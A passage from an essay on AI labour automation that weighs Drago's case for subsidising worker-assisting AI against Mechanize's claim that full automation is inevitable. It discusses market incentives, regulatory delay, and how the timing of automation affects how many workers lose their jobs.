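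These cases show that public money can make an alternative arrive sooner, which supports the case for grants and prizes, but they don't show that the alternative will replace what it competes with. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so solar could take over once it was cheap. But automating a job saves an employer a whole wage, which AI that assists the worker can't do. Subsidies for AI that assists people might therefore have to continue for as long as employers could save money by automating.

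Drago thinks the market will help. People whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and because they outnumber the firms that want to automate, the makers of such tools could improve them faster. He worries that this market will shrink if many people lose their incomes first, so he wants developers to start now. The plan is weak because a model that makes these tools better usually also makes AI better at replacing the people who use them. Drago also relied partly on how poor AI agents were in October 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He admits he can't guarantee that his approach will work, and adds that Mechanize can't guarantee its prediction either.

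Mechanize's essay leaves more room for steering than its title suggests. Mechanize denies only that humanity can give up a transformative technology entirely, and says that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". The measures in the table change how soon firms automate, in which occupations and on what terms, and none requires anyone to give up AI. Mechanize also argues that delay is undesirable because automation could bring medical cures and great wealth, but that is a separate argument about what people should want.

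The timing of automation could matter more to workers than the eventual outcome. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance of wages falling below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, a range that spans several generations. Suppose 5% of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year and employers replace none of them. If full automation arrives after two years, 90% of the original workers lose their jobs, compared with 60% if it arrives after ten. A delay would also give governments time to prepare for when redistribution does more good than steering. The delay would help young people much less, because an occupation that shrinks this way hires no beginners.
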